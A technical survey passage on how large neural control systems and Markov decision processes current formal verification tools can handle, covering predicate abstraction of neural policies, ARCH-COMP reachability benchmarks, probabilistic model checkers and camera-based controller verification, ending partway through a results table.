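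In 2022, Vinzent and colleagues adapted the method to neural policies, networks that select an action in each state. The rules for the actions' effects are known, and the variables are bounded integers. In their small example, *x* and *y* lie between 0 and 5, the only statement is "*x* is at least *y*", and an action subtracts 1 from *x*. When *x* = *y* = 1, the action makes the statement false, so the ordinary abstraction has an arrow from "true" to "false". The policy version keeps the arrow only if the network selects that action in at least one state where the action changes the statement from true to false. A solver can check this with a single copy of the network, however long the run is.

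Even these single-step queries were nearly intractable with a general solver. The method became practical once the researchers let the integers take fractional values, so that they could use Marabou, and then searched for whole-number solutions among Marabou's answers. They had to supply the statements by hand. With few statements, each abstract state covers a large range of network inputs and the queries are slow, but adding statements multiplies the abstract states. With an intermediate number, the method could be faster than verifying the same system without a policy, because the system reaches fewer states under a fixed policy.

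In the 2022 experiments, the abstraction proved the policies for stacking six and eight blocks safe from every start state, and the sliding-tile policies safe from 4,839 of 4,900 abstract start states. A program that enumerated the concrete states ran out of memory on both problems. On the racetrack, however, enumeration finished in under a second, while the abstraction proved nothing until it distinguished every state.

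*A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* criticised the method in 2023 for needing hand-made statements, access to the network's weights and a formal model of the task. Vinzent and colleagues removed the first requirement that year. Their tool starts with no statements and uses counterexample-guided refinement, a loop that adds detail where a spurious counterexample appears. It proved 14 of the 27 policies safe, found accidents for six and left seven undecided. No method in nuXmv proved any of them safe. The table shows some results for policies trained without regard to the cost of moves.

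| Problem | Neurons in each of two hidden layers | Statements | Time to prove safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four blocks | 16 | 19 | 9 seconds |
| Four blocks | 64 | 20 | 82 seconds |
| Six blocks | 64 | 34 | 99 minutes |
| Eight blocks | 16 | 64 | 8.1 hours |
| Eight blocks | 32 | 63 when stopped | undecided after 12 hours |
| Eight sliding tiles | 64 | 128 | 11.7 hours |

Later work has extended the method to more kinds of policies more than to larger networks. Vinzent and Hoffmann (2024), in *Neural Action Policy Safety Verification*, added support for policies that may select only actions allowed in the current state. *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction* replaces the network with a collection of decision trees and Marabou with a solver for such trees.

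The latest extension, *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026), covers actions with random outcomes and bounds the probability of an accident. The hidden layers still have 16 to 64 neurons. The tool finished 16 of 32 problems. For example, with four blocks and 64 neurons per layer, it took about two hours to bound the worst-case probability between 0.17 and 0.19. In ten of the 16, it found only that the probability is at least 0.95, which shows that the policy is unsafe but doesn't test whether the method can certify a safe one. Ten of the other runs hit their resource limits with the bounds still at 0.1 and 1.

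Vinzent and colleagues also translated the same problems for five general probabilistic model checkers. Two of these, Storm and PRISM, have engines based on decision diagrams, but those engines solved none of the problems. The five checkers solved only one problem between them, which had 16 neurons per layer, using Storm's ordinary state-by-state engine.

The single-step query still works for a learned dynamics model. Marabou can look for a state in one region that the model maps into another, much as it now looks for a state in which a policy network selects a given action. Finding new statements to refine the abstraction is harder. When a spurious path breaks the known rules, the refinement loop works backwards through them. For example, if the danger is "*x* is at least 7" and the action adds 1 to *x*, the next useful statement is "*x* is at least 6". In the sliding-tile proof with 64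 neurons per layer, only 12 of 66 rounds involved the policy network's decisions, and the known rules supplied the new statements in nearly all the others. If the rules are themselves a network, working back one step gives a condition on the output of the whole network, and working back ten steps gives a condition on ten nested copies, as in bounded model checking. The tool can also add detail by comparing single variables with fixed values. This would still work, but it again divides the state space into boxes.

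## How large are the neural control systems that reachability tools can verify?

Reachability tools start from one set of states, enclose every state the system could reach a moment later, and repeat this up to a time limit, without building a grid. One tool used this method to verify, in 33 seconds, a neural controller for a drone with twelve state variables, which is far too many for a grid. Yet no tool has fully verified a spacecraft docking task with only four variables.

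Most of the evidence comes from ARCH-COMP, the yearly competition whose benchmarks include the cart with the rotating arm. In every benchmark in its neural category, a neural network controls a system whose physics is described by known equations.

### Following one set through the loop

In most of the benchmarks, the controller reads the state at fixed intervals, such as every tenth of a second, and holds its output constant until the next reading. For each interval, the tool first computes a set that contains every output the network can produce from the current set of states. It then uses the system's equations to compute a tube that contains all the motion these states and outputs allow during the interval. The tool checks whether this tube overlaps the unsafe region, then begins the next interval from the set of possible states at the end of this one.

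The coasting cart shows the advantage over a grid. If it starts between 2 and 3 metres with an initial speed of 1 to 2 metres per second, the tool computes a position range of 3 to 5 metres after one second, 3.5 to 6 after two and 3.75 to 6.5 after three. The grid's spurious path came from rounding ranges up to whole cells. The tool never does this, so its computed set stays on the track.

A box in *n* dimensions takes only 2*n* numbers to store, or 24 for the drone. The tools mostly use more flexible shapes. Sasaki and colleagues write that CORA, for example, uses polynomial zonotopes, which can have curved edges, and that the computation needed for many operations on them grows only polynomially.

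A reachability proof covers only one starting set, one controller and a limited time. In a benchmark on the attitude of a rotating body, which has six variables, three tools each finished a proof within eight seconds, but the starting box was only 0.01 wide in each variable. If every variable could range from −1 to 1, covering all the starting states would take 200⁶, or 6.4 × 10¹³, such boxes.

### Why errors compound at each control step

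A tool that ignores how the control input depends on the state can become unable to prove a true property within a few steps. Suppose a controller moves the cart halfway back to the 5-metre mark every second, and the cart starts between 4 and 6 metres. After one second it must be between 4.5 and 5.5. A tool that treats the position and the controller's correction as independent adds the position range, 4 to 6, to the correction range, −0.5 to 0.5, and gets 3.5 to 6.5. The true range halves at every step, while the computed range grows by half. After four steps the computed range extends beyond both ends of the ten-metre track, although the cart must be within 7 centimetres of the middle.

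The shape of the set can cause a similar loss, called the wrapping effect. If each step turns a square by 45 degrees, the smallest upright box around it after one step is 1.41 times as wide as the square. If each step starts from the previous box and puts a new one around the result, the box is 32 times as wide as the original square after ten steps, even though the true square has not grown.

Better tools keep track of how the control input depends on the state. CROWN-Reach bounds the network's output above and below by linear functions of the state, then combines these bounds with a Taylor model of the physics, which is a polynomial plus an interval that covers the polynomial's error. In the cart example, suppose the linear bounds on the correction are accurate to within 10 centimetres. The range's half-width *r* then follows

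*r*ₖ₊₁ = ½*r*ₖ + 0.1,

and settles at 20 centimetres instead of growing without limit.

The factor of ½ comes from a controller that pulls carts together. If the system and the tool's approximations jointly stretch the set by 2% a step instead, the initial width grows by a factor of 2.7 over 50 steps and about 20,000 over 500, before any new error is added.

The new error also tends to increase with the size of the set. If the input to a ReLU neuron lies between −1 and 1, the best straight line above its output is 0.5 too high at zero. For inputs between −0.5 and 0.5, the gap is only 0.25, and if the range doesn't cross zero there is no gap. A wide set therefore loosens the bounds on the network, which makes the next set wider still, so a reachable set can remain manageable for many steps and then suddenly become too wide to be useful.

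### The record from 2019 to 2026

*ARCH-COMP19 Category Report* (2019) records the first contest for neural network control systems, in which three tools attempted five benchmarks. On average, each tool verified fewer than two (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2024, *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report*). By 2023 there were ten benchmarks, and two of the three competing tools could verify more instances than the year before (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2023, *ARCH-COMP23 Category Report*). That was also the first year in which all the tools ran on the same hardware. In 2024, five tools attempted twelve benchmarks, some of them harder versions of earlier ones.

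Progress then slowed. In *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025) counted only one more verified instance among the returning tools. In 2026, four tools attempted the same twelve benchmarks and got essentially the same results. The main change was speed. JuliaReach cut one proof from 40 minutes to 14 minutes and another from 232 seconds to 66 seconds.

The largest systems in the 2026 set have 12 state variables. No controller has more than a thousand neurons or more than five hidden layers. The table shows how long three of the tools took to produce a proof in 2026. "No proof" includes tasks for which a tool has no reported result.

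| Benchmark | Variables | Control steps | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 50 | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | 5.2 s | 3.2 s | 7.2 s |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | 4 | 20 | no proof | 67 s | 825 s |
| Navigation, standard controller | 4 | 30 | 412 s | 135 s | no proof |
| Navigation, robust controller | 4 | 30 | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
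| CartPole | 4 | 500 | 227 s, smaller starting set | no proof | no proof |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | no proof | no proof | smaller starting set only |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | 33 s | 3,466 s | smaller starting set only |

The fourth tool, immrax, assumes that the controller reacts continuously instead of at fixed intervals, which can change the result. The other three tools proved that the controller of a single pendulum meets its specification, but immrax found a run that violates it under continuous control.

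By 2026 at least one tool had reached a verdict on ten of the twelve benchmarks, which left little to gain except on CartPole and docking. No larger system was available to test whether the tools could handle 15 or 20 variables, so the flat results since 2024 don't establish the limit of the technology. Sasaki and colleagues call for larger networks and harder physics. However, the developers tune their tools for each benchmark, so the results are probably better than an engineer would get on a new system.

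### Twelve variables, one proof

Two of the benchmarks have twelve variables, but only one ended in a proof of correct behaviour. The other, a simple airplane model, has an unsafe controller, as CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach each showed within seven seconds by finding a run that leaves the permitted region. Disproving safety is much easier than proving it, because one such run is enough, however many variables the system has.

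The quadrotor, the drone from the opening example, has a controller with three hidden layers of 64 neurons each. The task is to show that the drone reaches an altitude between 0.94 and 1.06 metres and stays in that range, within a five-second run. Its three positions and three velocities can each start anywhere between −0.4 and 0.4, but its six angles and rotation rates start at zero, so the starting set has only six dimensions.

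CORA proved this in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach had to divide the starting set into 1,024 subsets and took 58 minutes, even though it checked them in parallel on a 64-core machine. JuliaReach could not complete the proof for the full set but succeeded in ten seconds when each of the six variables started between −0.004 and 0.004.

Results vary as much between tools as between systems, so the number of variables alone is a poor predictor of whether a particular tool will succeed. CORA was about a hundred times faster than CROWN-Reach on the quadrotor, but on the double pendulum, which has a third as many variables, CROWN-Reach found a proof and CORA did not.

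### Four variables, no full proof

In the docking task, a small spacecraft approaches another under a speed limit that falls as the distance between them shrinks. The limit is 0.2 metres per second plus roughly 0.002 for each metre of distance. The equations of motion are linear, and the proof needs to cover only 40 seconds.

Sasaki and colleagues blame the nonlinear specification, which compares the length of the velocity vector with the distance. That can't be the whole explanation, because CORA's reachable set grew out of control over time, and the specification doesn't affect how that set is computed. The controller may also contribute, since it has 512 hidden neurons, compared with 192 in the quadrotor's controller.

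The spacecraft can also start very close to the speed limit. In the worst case, it starts 99 metres away at 0.396 metres per second, where the limit is 0.403. JuliaReach did find a proof when the largest starting velocity along each axis was halved, which raises the worst-case margin from 0.007 to about 0.2 metres per second. Splitting the original velocities into four boxes of that size would not remove the difficulty, because each box would include one of the fastest starts.

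The CartPole controller balances a pole on a moving cart and acts every 0.02 seconds, or 500 times in the ten-second run. From the eighth second on, the cart's position and the pole's angle and angular velocity must all stay within 0.001 of zero, although the position and angle can start up to 0.1 away. The computed set must therefore shrink a hundredfold in those two directions, while every control step can add more error. Sasaki and colleagues suspect that most tools fail because of the high control frequency.

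CORA's proof covers a starting set with 40% of the original width in each variable, which is less than 3% of the original volume. Covering the whole original set would take 81 boxes of that size, or about five hours if each took as long as the first. Boxes further from the upright position may well be harder to verify.

In 2024 another tool, GoTube, verified the full CartPole task in 40 seconds, but with 90% confidence rather than a deterministic proof. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues explained that year that GoTube's statistical method does not carry errors from one time step into the next. The comparison supports the idea that accumulated error is a large part of the problem.

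### Training a controller that is easier to verify

The navigation benchmark separates the effect of training from that of size, because its two controllers have the same architecture (two hidden layers of 64 neurons) but were trained differently. A robot has six seconds to drive around an obstacle and reach a goal. One controller was trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on individual states. The other was trained with an algorithm that represented uncertainty about each state as a set and adjusted the weights according to the whole set.

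CORA verified the second controller in 2.3 seconds, compared with 412 seconds for the first. CROWN-Reach needed 25 subsets of the starting set for the second controller and 640 for the first. JuliaReach could verify only the second. Since the equations, the task and the number of neurons are the same, the difference must come from the trained weights.

This result is among the most useful in the competition because engineers can act on it before verification begins. If a controller responds similarly to nearby states, its outputs span a smaller range, and less error passes from one step to the next.

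Robust training does not ensure that a controller meets its specification. In the double-pendulum benchmark, the controller labelled "more robust" violates its specification, while the one labelled "less robust" satisfies a different, looser specification. The labels therefore don't show which controller would pass a given safety check.

### Splitting brings back exponential growth

When a reachable set grows too large, the tool usually divides the starting set and verifies each part separately. Smaller parts give tighter bounds on the network, and a proof for every part is a proof for the whole set. But if *d* variables have uncertain starting values and the tool divides each range into *s* parts, it has to check *s*ᵈ subsets.

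The exponent is smaller than for a grid over all *n* variables, because *d* counts only the variables whose starting value is uncertain. A tool can also split some variables more finely than others. CROWN-Reach divided three of the quadrotor's six uncertain variables into eight parts each and one into two, and left the other two undivided. Dividing all six into eight parts would have given 262,144 subsets, and at the same speed the proof would have taken ten days instead of 58 minutes.

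The quadrotor's full starting set is 100 times wider in each of six directions than the one JuliaReach could handle, so covering it would take 10¹² boxes of the smaller size. At ten seconds each, that is more than 300,000 years of computation. Larger boxes might work in some directions, but JuliaReach would still need far tighter bounds to make splitting practical.

The number of parts a proof needs depends heavily on the tool. In the 2025 results of Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, NNV used 1,400 regions for the single pendulum, which has only two variables, while JuliaReach used 12. On the cart with the rotating arm, JuliaReach needed 240 boxes for the 20-second safety task and CROWN-Reach needed 12. A better enclosure can therefore save more work than a faster computer, as long as it keeps *s* close to one.

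Discrete choices can cause the same growth even without splitting. In VerticalCAS, a benchmark based on an aircraft collision-avoidance system, a network issues advice to the pilot every second, and the pilot can often respond with any of three accelerations. Over ten steps that allows up to 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences. The specification covers all of them, but the organisers let tools that cannot efficiently handle them all consider just one acceleration at each step, either the middle one or the one that brings the aircraft closest together. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach used this simplification, so their proofs cover only a few of the permitted patterns of pilot behaviour.

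### Larger networks and learned physics

Tools can analyse larger networks when the network is not part of a control loop. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) summarise a separate contest for verifying networks in isolation in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. A typical task is to check whether every input in a given set produces an acceptable output. Sasaki and colleagues note that some networks that tools can analyse this way are more complex than any controller in their own benchmarks.

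Control loops are harder to verify than isolated networks because errors in the bounds accumulate. Verifying a network in isolation requires bounds for only one pass through it. The quadrotor proof needs bounds for 50 successive passes, and CartPole for 500, with the error from each pass widening the range of inputs to the next. CROWN-Reach extends a successful verifier whose bounding method can scale to very large isolated networks. But verifying a large image classifier in isolation does not imply that the same network could be verified in a control loop. The ARCH-COMP controllers avoid the further problem of image inputs, since none receives more than 12 numbers.

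Learned dynamics would make the loop even harder to verify, because a second network would replace the known equations and the tools would have to bound both networks at every step. The tools would also lose helpful structure in the equations. For example, none of the quadrotor's twelve rates of change depends directly on its position, so uncertainty about position affects the motion only through the controller. A network trained on flight data would probably not reproduce this independence exactly, which would give errors another way to spread.

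Training for verifiability may also help less with dynamics models than with controllers. An engineer can choose a controller that reacts gently to small changes, but a dynamics model has to match the physical system. If nearby states of that system move apart quickly, a model trained to keep them together would be easier to verify but would misrepresent the system.

In 2024 Manzanas Lopez and colleagues considered adding neural ODEs, which can represent learned dynamics, to ARCH-COMP, and expected them to make the benchmarks more complex. The organisers instead reused the same twelve benchmarks in 2025 and 2026. The twelve-variable proof is therefore a record for neural controllers of systems with known physics, and ARCH-COMP has no corresponding result for a system whose physics a network has learned.

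## How large a Markov decision process can a probabilistic model checker solve?

Reachability tools compute which states are possible, but not how probable they are. To prove that a cart stays on its track with probability at least 0.99, an engineer needs an MDP or an interval MDP, and a probabilistic model checker to solve it. PRISM and Storm, two widely used checkers, could solve almost none of Vinzent and colleagues' neural-policy problems. They do much better on the models they were built for, such as communication protocols and randomised algorithms.

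Probabilistic model checkers can solve Markov decision processes (MDPs) with more than ten million states, provided that each state has few successors. Models derived from learned dynamics tend to have many successors per state, and a large computer can then run out of memory at about 50,000 states. *Wasserstein Auto-Encoded MDPs* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2023) extracted MDPs with at most 16,384 states from simulated control tasks. Models of that size are easy to solve, and the main difficulty is building one that is accurate enough to be worth solving.

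### What the solver computes

The basic query is for the highest or lowest probability of reaching a given set of states. Suppose a rolling cart can brake or coast. Braking stops it safely with probability 0.8, sends it off the track with probability 0.1 and leaves it rolling with probability 0.1. Coasting has the same three outcomes, with probabilities 0.3, 0.05 and 0.65.

Value iteration computes the best chance of stopping safely within one step, then within two, and so on. For one step the answer is 0.8, by braking. For two steps, braking gives 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.88, while coasting gives 0.3 + 0.65 × 0.8 = 0.82. The third round gives 0.888, and the values approach 8/9. In general, each round computes

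*V*ₖ₊₁(*s*) = maxₐ Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *V*ₖ(*s*′)

for every state *s* outside the target set, where the sum runs over all successors *s*′ and target states always have the value 1. To find the worst case over all controllers, the checker makes the accidents the target.

Linear programming finds the limit directly, as the smallest *v* that satisfies one inequality per action. Here the inequalities are *v* ≥ 0.8 + 0.1*v* and *v* ≥ 0.3 + 0.65*v*, which again give 8/9. A model with a million states and four actions per state needs a million unknowns and four million inequalities.

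Most implementations of value iteration stop when the values barely change, which doesn't guarantee that they are close to the limit. Suppose a machine has a one in ten million chance of an accident each second and the same chance of shutting down safely. The true probability of an eventual accident is 50%, but a checker that stops once the relative change falls below one in a million will report about 8%. *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (Hensel, Junges and colleagues, 2020) acknowledges that standard value iteration is, strictly speaking, unsound. Storm also offers sound methods, which guarantee the precision of the result apart from rounding errors, and exact arithmetic, which is much slower.

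For an interval MDP, the solver also has to choose the least favourable probabilities within the intervals in each round. Suppose the cart stops with probability 0.6 to 0.9, keeps rolling with 0 to 0.3 and leaves the track with 0.05 to 0.2. The solver first gives each outcome its minimum, for a total of 0.65. It then assigns the remaining 0.35 to the worst outcomes first, so 0.15 goes to leaving the track and 0.2 to rolling. If stopping is worth 1, rolling 0.8 and leaving the track 0, the lower bound is 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.76.

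### Explicit tables and decision diagrams

A checker's explicit engine stores the model as a sparse matrix, which lists only the transitions with non-zero probability, so its memory use is roughly proportional to the number of these transitions. The alternative is a decision diagram that can store a table of probabilities because it ends in numbers instead of "yes" or "no". These diagrams often grow during the computation because states that started with the same value can end up with different ones.

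Hensel and colleagues ran Storm on 96 benchmarks with 12 gigabytes of memory and a 30-minute time limit. The explicit engine solved 73, ran out of memory on 16, ran out of time on only three and gave wrong answers on the other four. The engine based on decision diagrams solved 40 but did not support another 42. When Storm chose its engine automatically from simple features of each model, it solved 84.

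*Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (Andriushchenko, Bork and colleagues, 2024) reports on the 2023 edition of QComp, a friendly competition for probabilistic model checkers. This edition timed the tools on stochastic games. A stochastic game is an MDP in which an opponent controls some of the states, so solving one is at least as hard as solving an MDP of the same size. Each tool had one processor core, 8 gigabytes of memory and ten minutes.

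| Game | States | Tempest, explicit | PRISM-games, decision diagrams | PET, guaranteed precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ManyMec | 75,002 | 99 s | timeout | timeout |
| Hallway | 2,025,000 | 101 s | 4 s | 40 s |
| Investors | 14,569,251 | 171 s | 63 s | timeout |
| Safe navigation | 17,052,941 | timeout | 111 s | timeout |

The decision diagrams handled 17 million states in less than two minutes but failed on a game with 75,002 states, so the number of states alone is a poor guide to what such an engine can solve. Requiring guaranteed precision also reduces the size of the models that tools can solve. The largest game that any tool solved with an error of at most one in a million had about four million states.

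Building the state space of a hand-written model is rarely the obstacle. Andriushchenko and colleagues also timed tools building the complete state spaces of 229 benchmarks on a machine with 128 gigabytes of memory. Storm's explicit engine built 202 of them within half an hour, other tools built two more, and no tool built the remaining 25.

### Why learned models run out of memory sooner

In a hand-written model of a protocol, a message either arrives or gets lost, so a state may have just two successors. If a learned model has Gaussian noise, any cell of its grid can follow any other. Any code can also follow any other in a network that predicts discrete codes, because the usual output functions never produce a probability of exactly zero.

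More noise gives each state more successors in the benchmarks that Mathiesen, Lahijanian and Laurenti (2024) used for *IntervalMDP.jl*, a solver for interval MDPs that can run on a graphics processor. Their largest abstractions of a cart with a pole have 3,841 states. At the lowest noise level, each state has 161 successors on average. With ten times as much noise, the average is 2,243, or 58% of all states. At this higher noise level, doubling the number of states multiplies the number of transitions by more than 3.5, close to the factor of four for a model in which every state can follow every other.

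Their solver stores a transition as an 8-byte probability and a 4-byte state number. For a model with 2²⁰ states (about a million), four actions and 50 successors per state and action, this comes to

2²⁰ × 4 × 50 × 12 bytes ≈ 2.5 gigabytes,

which fits on a laptop. If every state is a successor, it comes to

2²⁰ × 4 × 2²⁰ × 12 bytes ≈ 53 terabytes.

A machine with 128 gigabytes of memory could store about 53 million states in the sparse case and 52,000 in the dense one. An interval MDP needs roughly twice the memory because it stores two bounds per transition. Keeping the model on disk, as the checker MCSTA can, doesn't help much. At 5 gigabytes a second, reading 53 terabytes once takes about three hours, so 200 rounds of value iteration would take more than three weeks.

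Faster processors reduce computation time much more than memory use. The largest interval MDP in tests by Mathiesen and colleagues has 42,634 states, three actions and 48 million transitions. PRISM took 1,235 seconds to compute 200 steps, while a graphics processor took 30. Memory use fell only from 6.3 to 4.9 gigabytes, or about 100 bytes per transition. *Scalable control synthesis for stochastic systems via structural IMDP abstractions* (2024) also describes memory as often the main bottleneck for interval MDPs. PRISM can't use decision diagrams here because it solves interval MDPs only with its explicit engine.

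An engineer can make the model sparser by deleting improbable transitions, but must count the deleted probability as the probability of an accident to keep the result sound. If the deletions remove at most one millionth of the probability at each step, the bound on the probability of an accident within 100 steps rises by at most 0.0001. Over a million steps, the same loss per step could make the bound useless.

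Another way to save memory is to record less about each transition. In *Beyond Interval MDPs*, Gracia and Lahijanian (2025) assign one fixed probability to a whole cluster of successor states, and the solver uses the worst state in the cluster. This removes the need for linear programming, and they report a favourable trade-off between the tightness of the bounds, memory and time. *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (2026) splits the transitions by state variable, which saves a lot of memory when the variables are largely independent.

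### Exploring only part of the model

Some tools, including PET and one of Storm's engines, can avoid building the whole model. They start from the initial state, explore the states that seem most relevant, and compute lower and upper bounds on the probability of an accident. The lower bound treats unexplored states as safe, and the upper bound treats them as accidents. If no controller can reach an unexplored state with a probability above 0.001, the bounds differ by at most 0.001, however many states remain unexplored.

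The saving from partial exploration depends on how the probability is distributed. In QComp 2023, the tool Ragtimer used partial exploration to find lower bounds on the probabilities of rare events. Andriushchenko and colleagues report that it found 3.0 × 10⁻⁷ for an event whose true probability is 3.06 × 10⁻⁷, but only 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁸ for another whose true probability is 1.7 × 10⁻⁷. A lower bound on the probability of an accident can also show only that a system is dangerous, not that it is safe.

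Partial exploration suits a learned model if nearly all the probability from each state falls on a few successors. If noise spreads the probability over half the state space, as in the cart-pole example, the explored part will soon grow large. Compositional methods also avoid storing the full table by solving parts of an MDP separately, and sampling avoids it by estimating probabilities from simulated runs.

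### MDPs extracted from learned models

The easiest case is a neural policy in an environment whose rules are known. COOL-MC, a tool published in 2022, starts with a hand-written MDP, queries the trained network for an action in each state it reaches, and passes the resulting model to Storm. Edoardo Bacci and David Parker's method uses interval MDPs to handle policies over continuous states, but Delgrange and colleagues point out that it also relies on a known model of the environment.

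Delgrange and colleagues learn a model from data rather than assuming one. They run a policy trained by reinforcement learning and record what happens. From these data they train an encoder that turns each state into a short string of bits, a network that predicts the next string, and a new policy that chooses actions from the bits alone. The guarantees apply only to this "distilled" policy, which replaces the original.

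Their first version, the variational auto-encoded MDP of 2022, was slow to train, could collapse all states into a single code and predicted each bit independently. In their small example of the last problem, a state leads to code 100 half the time and to 010 and 011 a quarter of the time each. Predicting the bits independently can match the frequency of each bit, but it puts three-eighths of the probability on codes that represent no state, some of which are labelled both "goal" and "unsafe".

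The 2023 Wasserstein version predicts each bit from the ones before it. It is trained to minimise the Wasserstein distance between the latent model's behaviour and the recorded behaviour. Training was up to ten times faster, and the models were generally better. Delgrange and colleagues tested it on five standard control tasks and checked how likely the distilled policy was to fail before the end of an episode, for example by letting the pole fall or not reaching its goal. The last two columns of the table use a discount factor of 0.99.

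| Task | Variables | Latent states | Reward loss | Transition loss | Bound on average difference | Discounted failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 4 | 512 (9 bits) | 0.005 | 0.40 | 40 | 0.032 |
| MountainCar | 2 | 1,024 (10 bits) | 0.014 | 0.38 | 39 | 0 |
| Acrobot | 6 | 8,192 (13 bits) | 0.035 | 0.65 | 68 | 0.002 |
| LunarLander | 8 | 16,384 (14 bits) | 0.021 | 0.13 | 15 | 0.070 |
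| Pendulum | 3 | 8,192 (13 bits) | 0.027 | 0.54 | 56 | 0.035 |

The failure probabilities look low partly because of discounting, which multiplies a failure's weight by 0.99 for every step before it happens. A failure at step 200 has only 13% of its full weight. If all of CartPole's failures happened at step 200, its discounted 3.2% would correspond to an actual failure probability of about 24%.

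The two losses measure how far the latent model's rewards and transitions are from the real ones, on average over the states that the distilled policy visits. Delgrange and colleagues estimate upper limits for both from samples, with a stated confidence. Their theorem then bounds the average difference in behaviour between a real state and its latent code by

(*L*_R + *γL*_P) / (1 − *γ*),

where *L*_R is the reward loss, *L*_P is the transition loss and *γ* is the discount factor. The difference covers discounted properties such as the probability of an accident. If the bound is small, a probability computed in the latent model is close to the real one on average.

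With *γ* = 0.99, the formula multiplies the losses by about 100, giving results from 15 to 68. Two probabilities can never differ by more than 1, so the theorem gives no information about the failure probabilities in the table.

The latent model is not a sound abstraction, because even a small bound would only cover the average. States that the policy rarely visits have little influence on that average, and accidents tend to happen in such states. The theorem also gives a bound for any two states with the same code, but it multiplies the average bound by the sum of the inverses of their visiting probabilities, which is 20,000 for two states that each occur once in 10,000 steps.

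The models are probably much better than these bounds suggest, though the evidence is only empirical. The discounted return measured in the real environment differed from the latent model's prediction by 0.04 for LunarLander and by at most 4.3 for the other tasks. Rewards lie between −½ and ½, and the return can't exceed 50.

Even if every latent state can follow every other, the LunarLander model has at most 805 million transitions, or 9.7 gigabytes at 12 bytes each. A workstation can store and solve a model of this size. But the two losses would have to total about 0.0001 to bring the bound down to 0.01, and LunarLander's total 0.15, about 1,500 times too much. More latent bits might reduce the losses, but each additional bit quadruples the size of a dense table, so six more would increase it to about 40 terabytes. The discrete part of DreamerV3's latent state alone corresponds to 160 bits.

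## What has been abstracted and verified in environments seen through images?

Researchers have verified controllers that steer by camera images, but only for vehicles whose motion depends on two or three variables, and only after replacing the camera with something easier to analyse. The physics always came from known equations or hand-written rules. Researchers who learned the dynamics from images have estimated safety but not proved it.

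A grid over the pixels themselves is infeasible, since even a greyscale picture of 8 by 16 pixels has 128 variables. It is also hard to specify which pictures the proof should cover, because an engineer can write down a range of positions on a runway but not the set of all pictures that look like a runway. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) notes that safety properties are similarly hard to define in terms of pixels. Most methods therefore approximate the camera and work with the vehicle's few variables instead.

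### Replacing the camera with an image generator

Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, verified a network that steers a taxiing aircraft using pictures from a camera on its wing. The state consists of the aircraft's distance *p* from the centreline and its heading error *θ*. The network estimates both from an 8 by 16 greyscale picture, and the steering angle is −0.74*p* − 0.44*θ*.

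Katz and colleagues replaced the camera with a conditional generative adversarial network (cGAN), trained on 10,000 flight simulator pictures of the same 200-metre stretch of runway. Its generator produces a picture from a state and two random numbers, called latent variables. These account for differences that the state doesn't determine, such as whether a dash of the centreline is in view. During training, a second network learns to distinguish generated pictures from simulator pictures, while the generator learns to produce pictures that the second network misclassifies. Because most verification tools need simple ReLU layers, the researchers trained a smaller network, with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, to imitate the generator.

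Katz and colleagues fed the generator's output directly into the controller. The joined network has only four inputs (two state variables and two latent variables), and the image is one of its inner layers. The rest of the method is similar to the grid construction for the cart. They divided the position, from −11 to 11 metres, and the heading, from −30 to 30 degrees, into 128 intervals each, which gives 16,384 cells. For each cell, a network verifier bounded the steering angle over all states in the cell and all values of the latent variables. They then used the equations of motion to turn these bounds into a box of possible next states.

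The latent variables add no cells, because the verifier covers their whole range at once. The analysis proved that the aircraft stays on the runway if it starts anywhere between the edges with a reasonably small heading error. It was inconclusive for states near an edge with the aircraft pointing outwards. If the heading error starts below 10 degrees, the reachable set shrinks within 16 seconds to a small region around the centreline and stays there.

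This proof is about the controller joined to the generator, so it covers only images that the generator can produce. To test how much that leaves out, Katz and colleagues computed the distance from each training image to the nearest image the generator can produce. They found that an alternative generator drew only the gaps between the centreline dashes, so a proof using it would not have covered most of the runway.

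But a small distance between two pictures doesn't guarantee that the controller's outputs for them will be similar, since small changes to an image can cause errors in a neural network's output. The test also used only training pictures, and Katz and colleagues left other weather and other times of day to future work.

### What tighter analysis costs

*Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) keeps the image generator but removes two sources of error. One was that Katz and colleagues had computed the range of steering angles separately from the range of states, which loses the connection between them. In a step they call composition, Cai and colleagues add the equations of motion to the joined network so that the verifier bounds the next state directly.

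The other error comes from rounding each result up to whole cells, the same rounding that sent the coasting cart off its track. To round less often, Cai and colleagues chain two or three copies of the generator, controller and equations into one larger network and round only after the last copy. This "unrolling" makes the network deeper and adds a new set of latent variables for every step.

The region in which the taxiing aircraft finally settles covers 661 cells with the original method, 383 with composition alone, and 240 with composition and two unrolled steps. The two-step analysis took about 3,955 hours, or 165 days on a single machine, compared with 51 hours for one step.

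Their second system is a car that must brake before it hits a stopped vehicle. Its state is the distance, up to 60 metres, and the speed, up to 30 metres per second, divided into a grid of 10,000 cells. Two controllers were tested on images of 32 by 32 pixels. One is a convolutional network, the usual design for images, and the other adds attention layers, as in a transformer. The transformer version uses colour, so each image has 3,072 values, 24 times as many as a runway image. The table shows how many cells the analysis proved safe.

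| Controller | Decisions per second | Unsafe in simulation | Proved, 1 step | Proved, 2 steps | Proved, 3 steps | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 20 | 3,463 | 0 | 384 | 2,669 | 3,868 |
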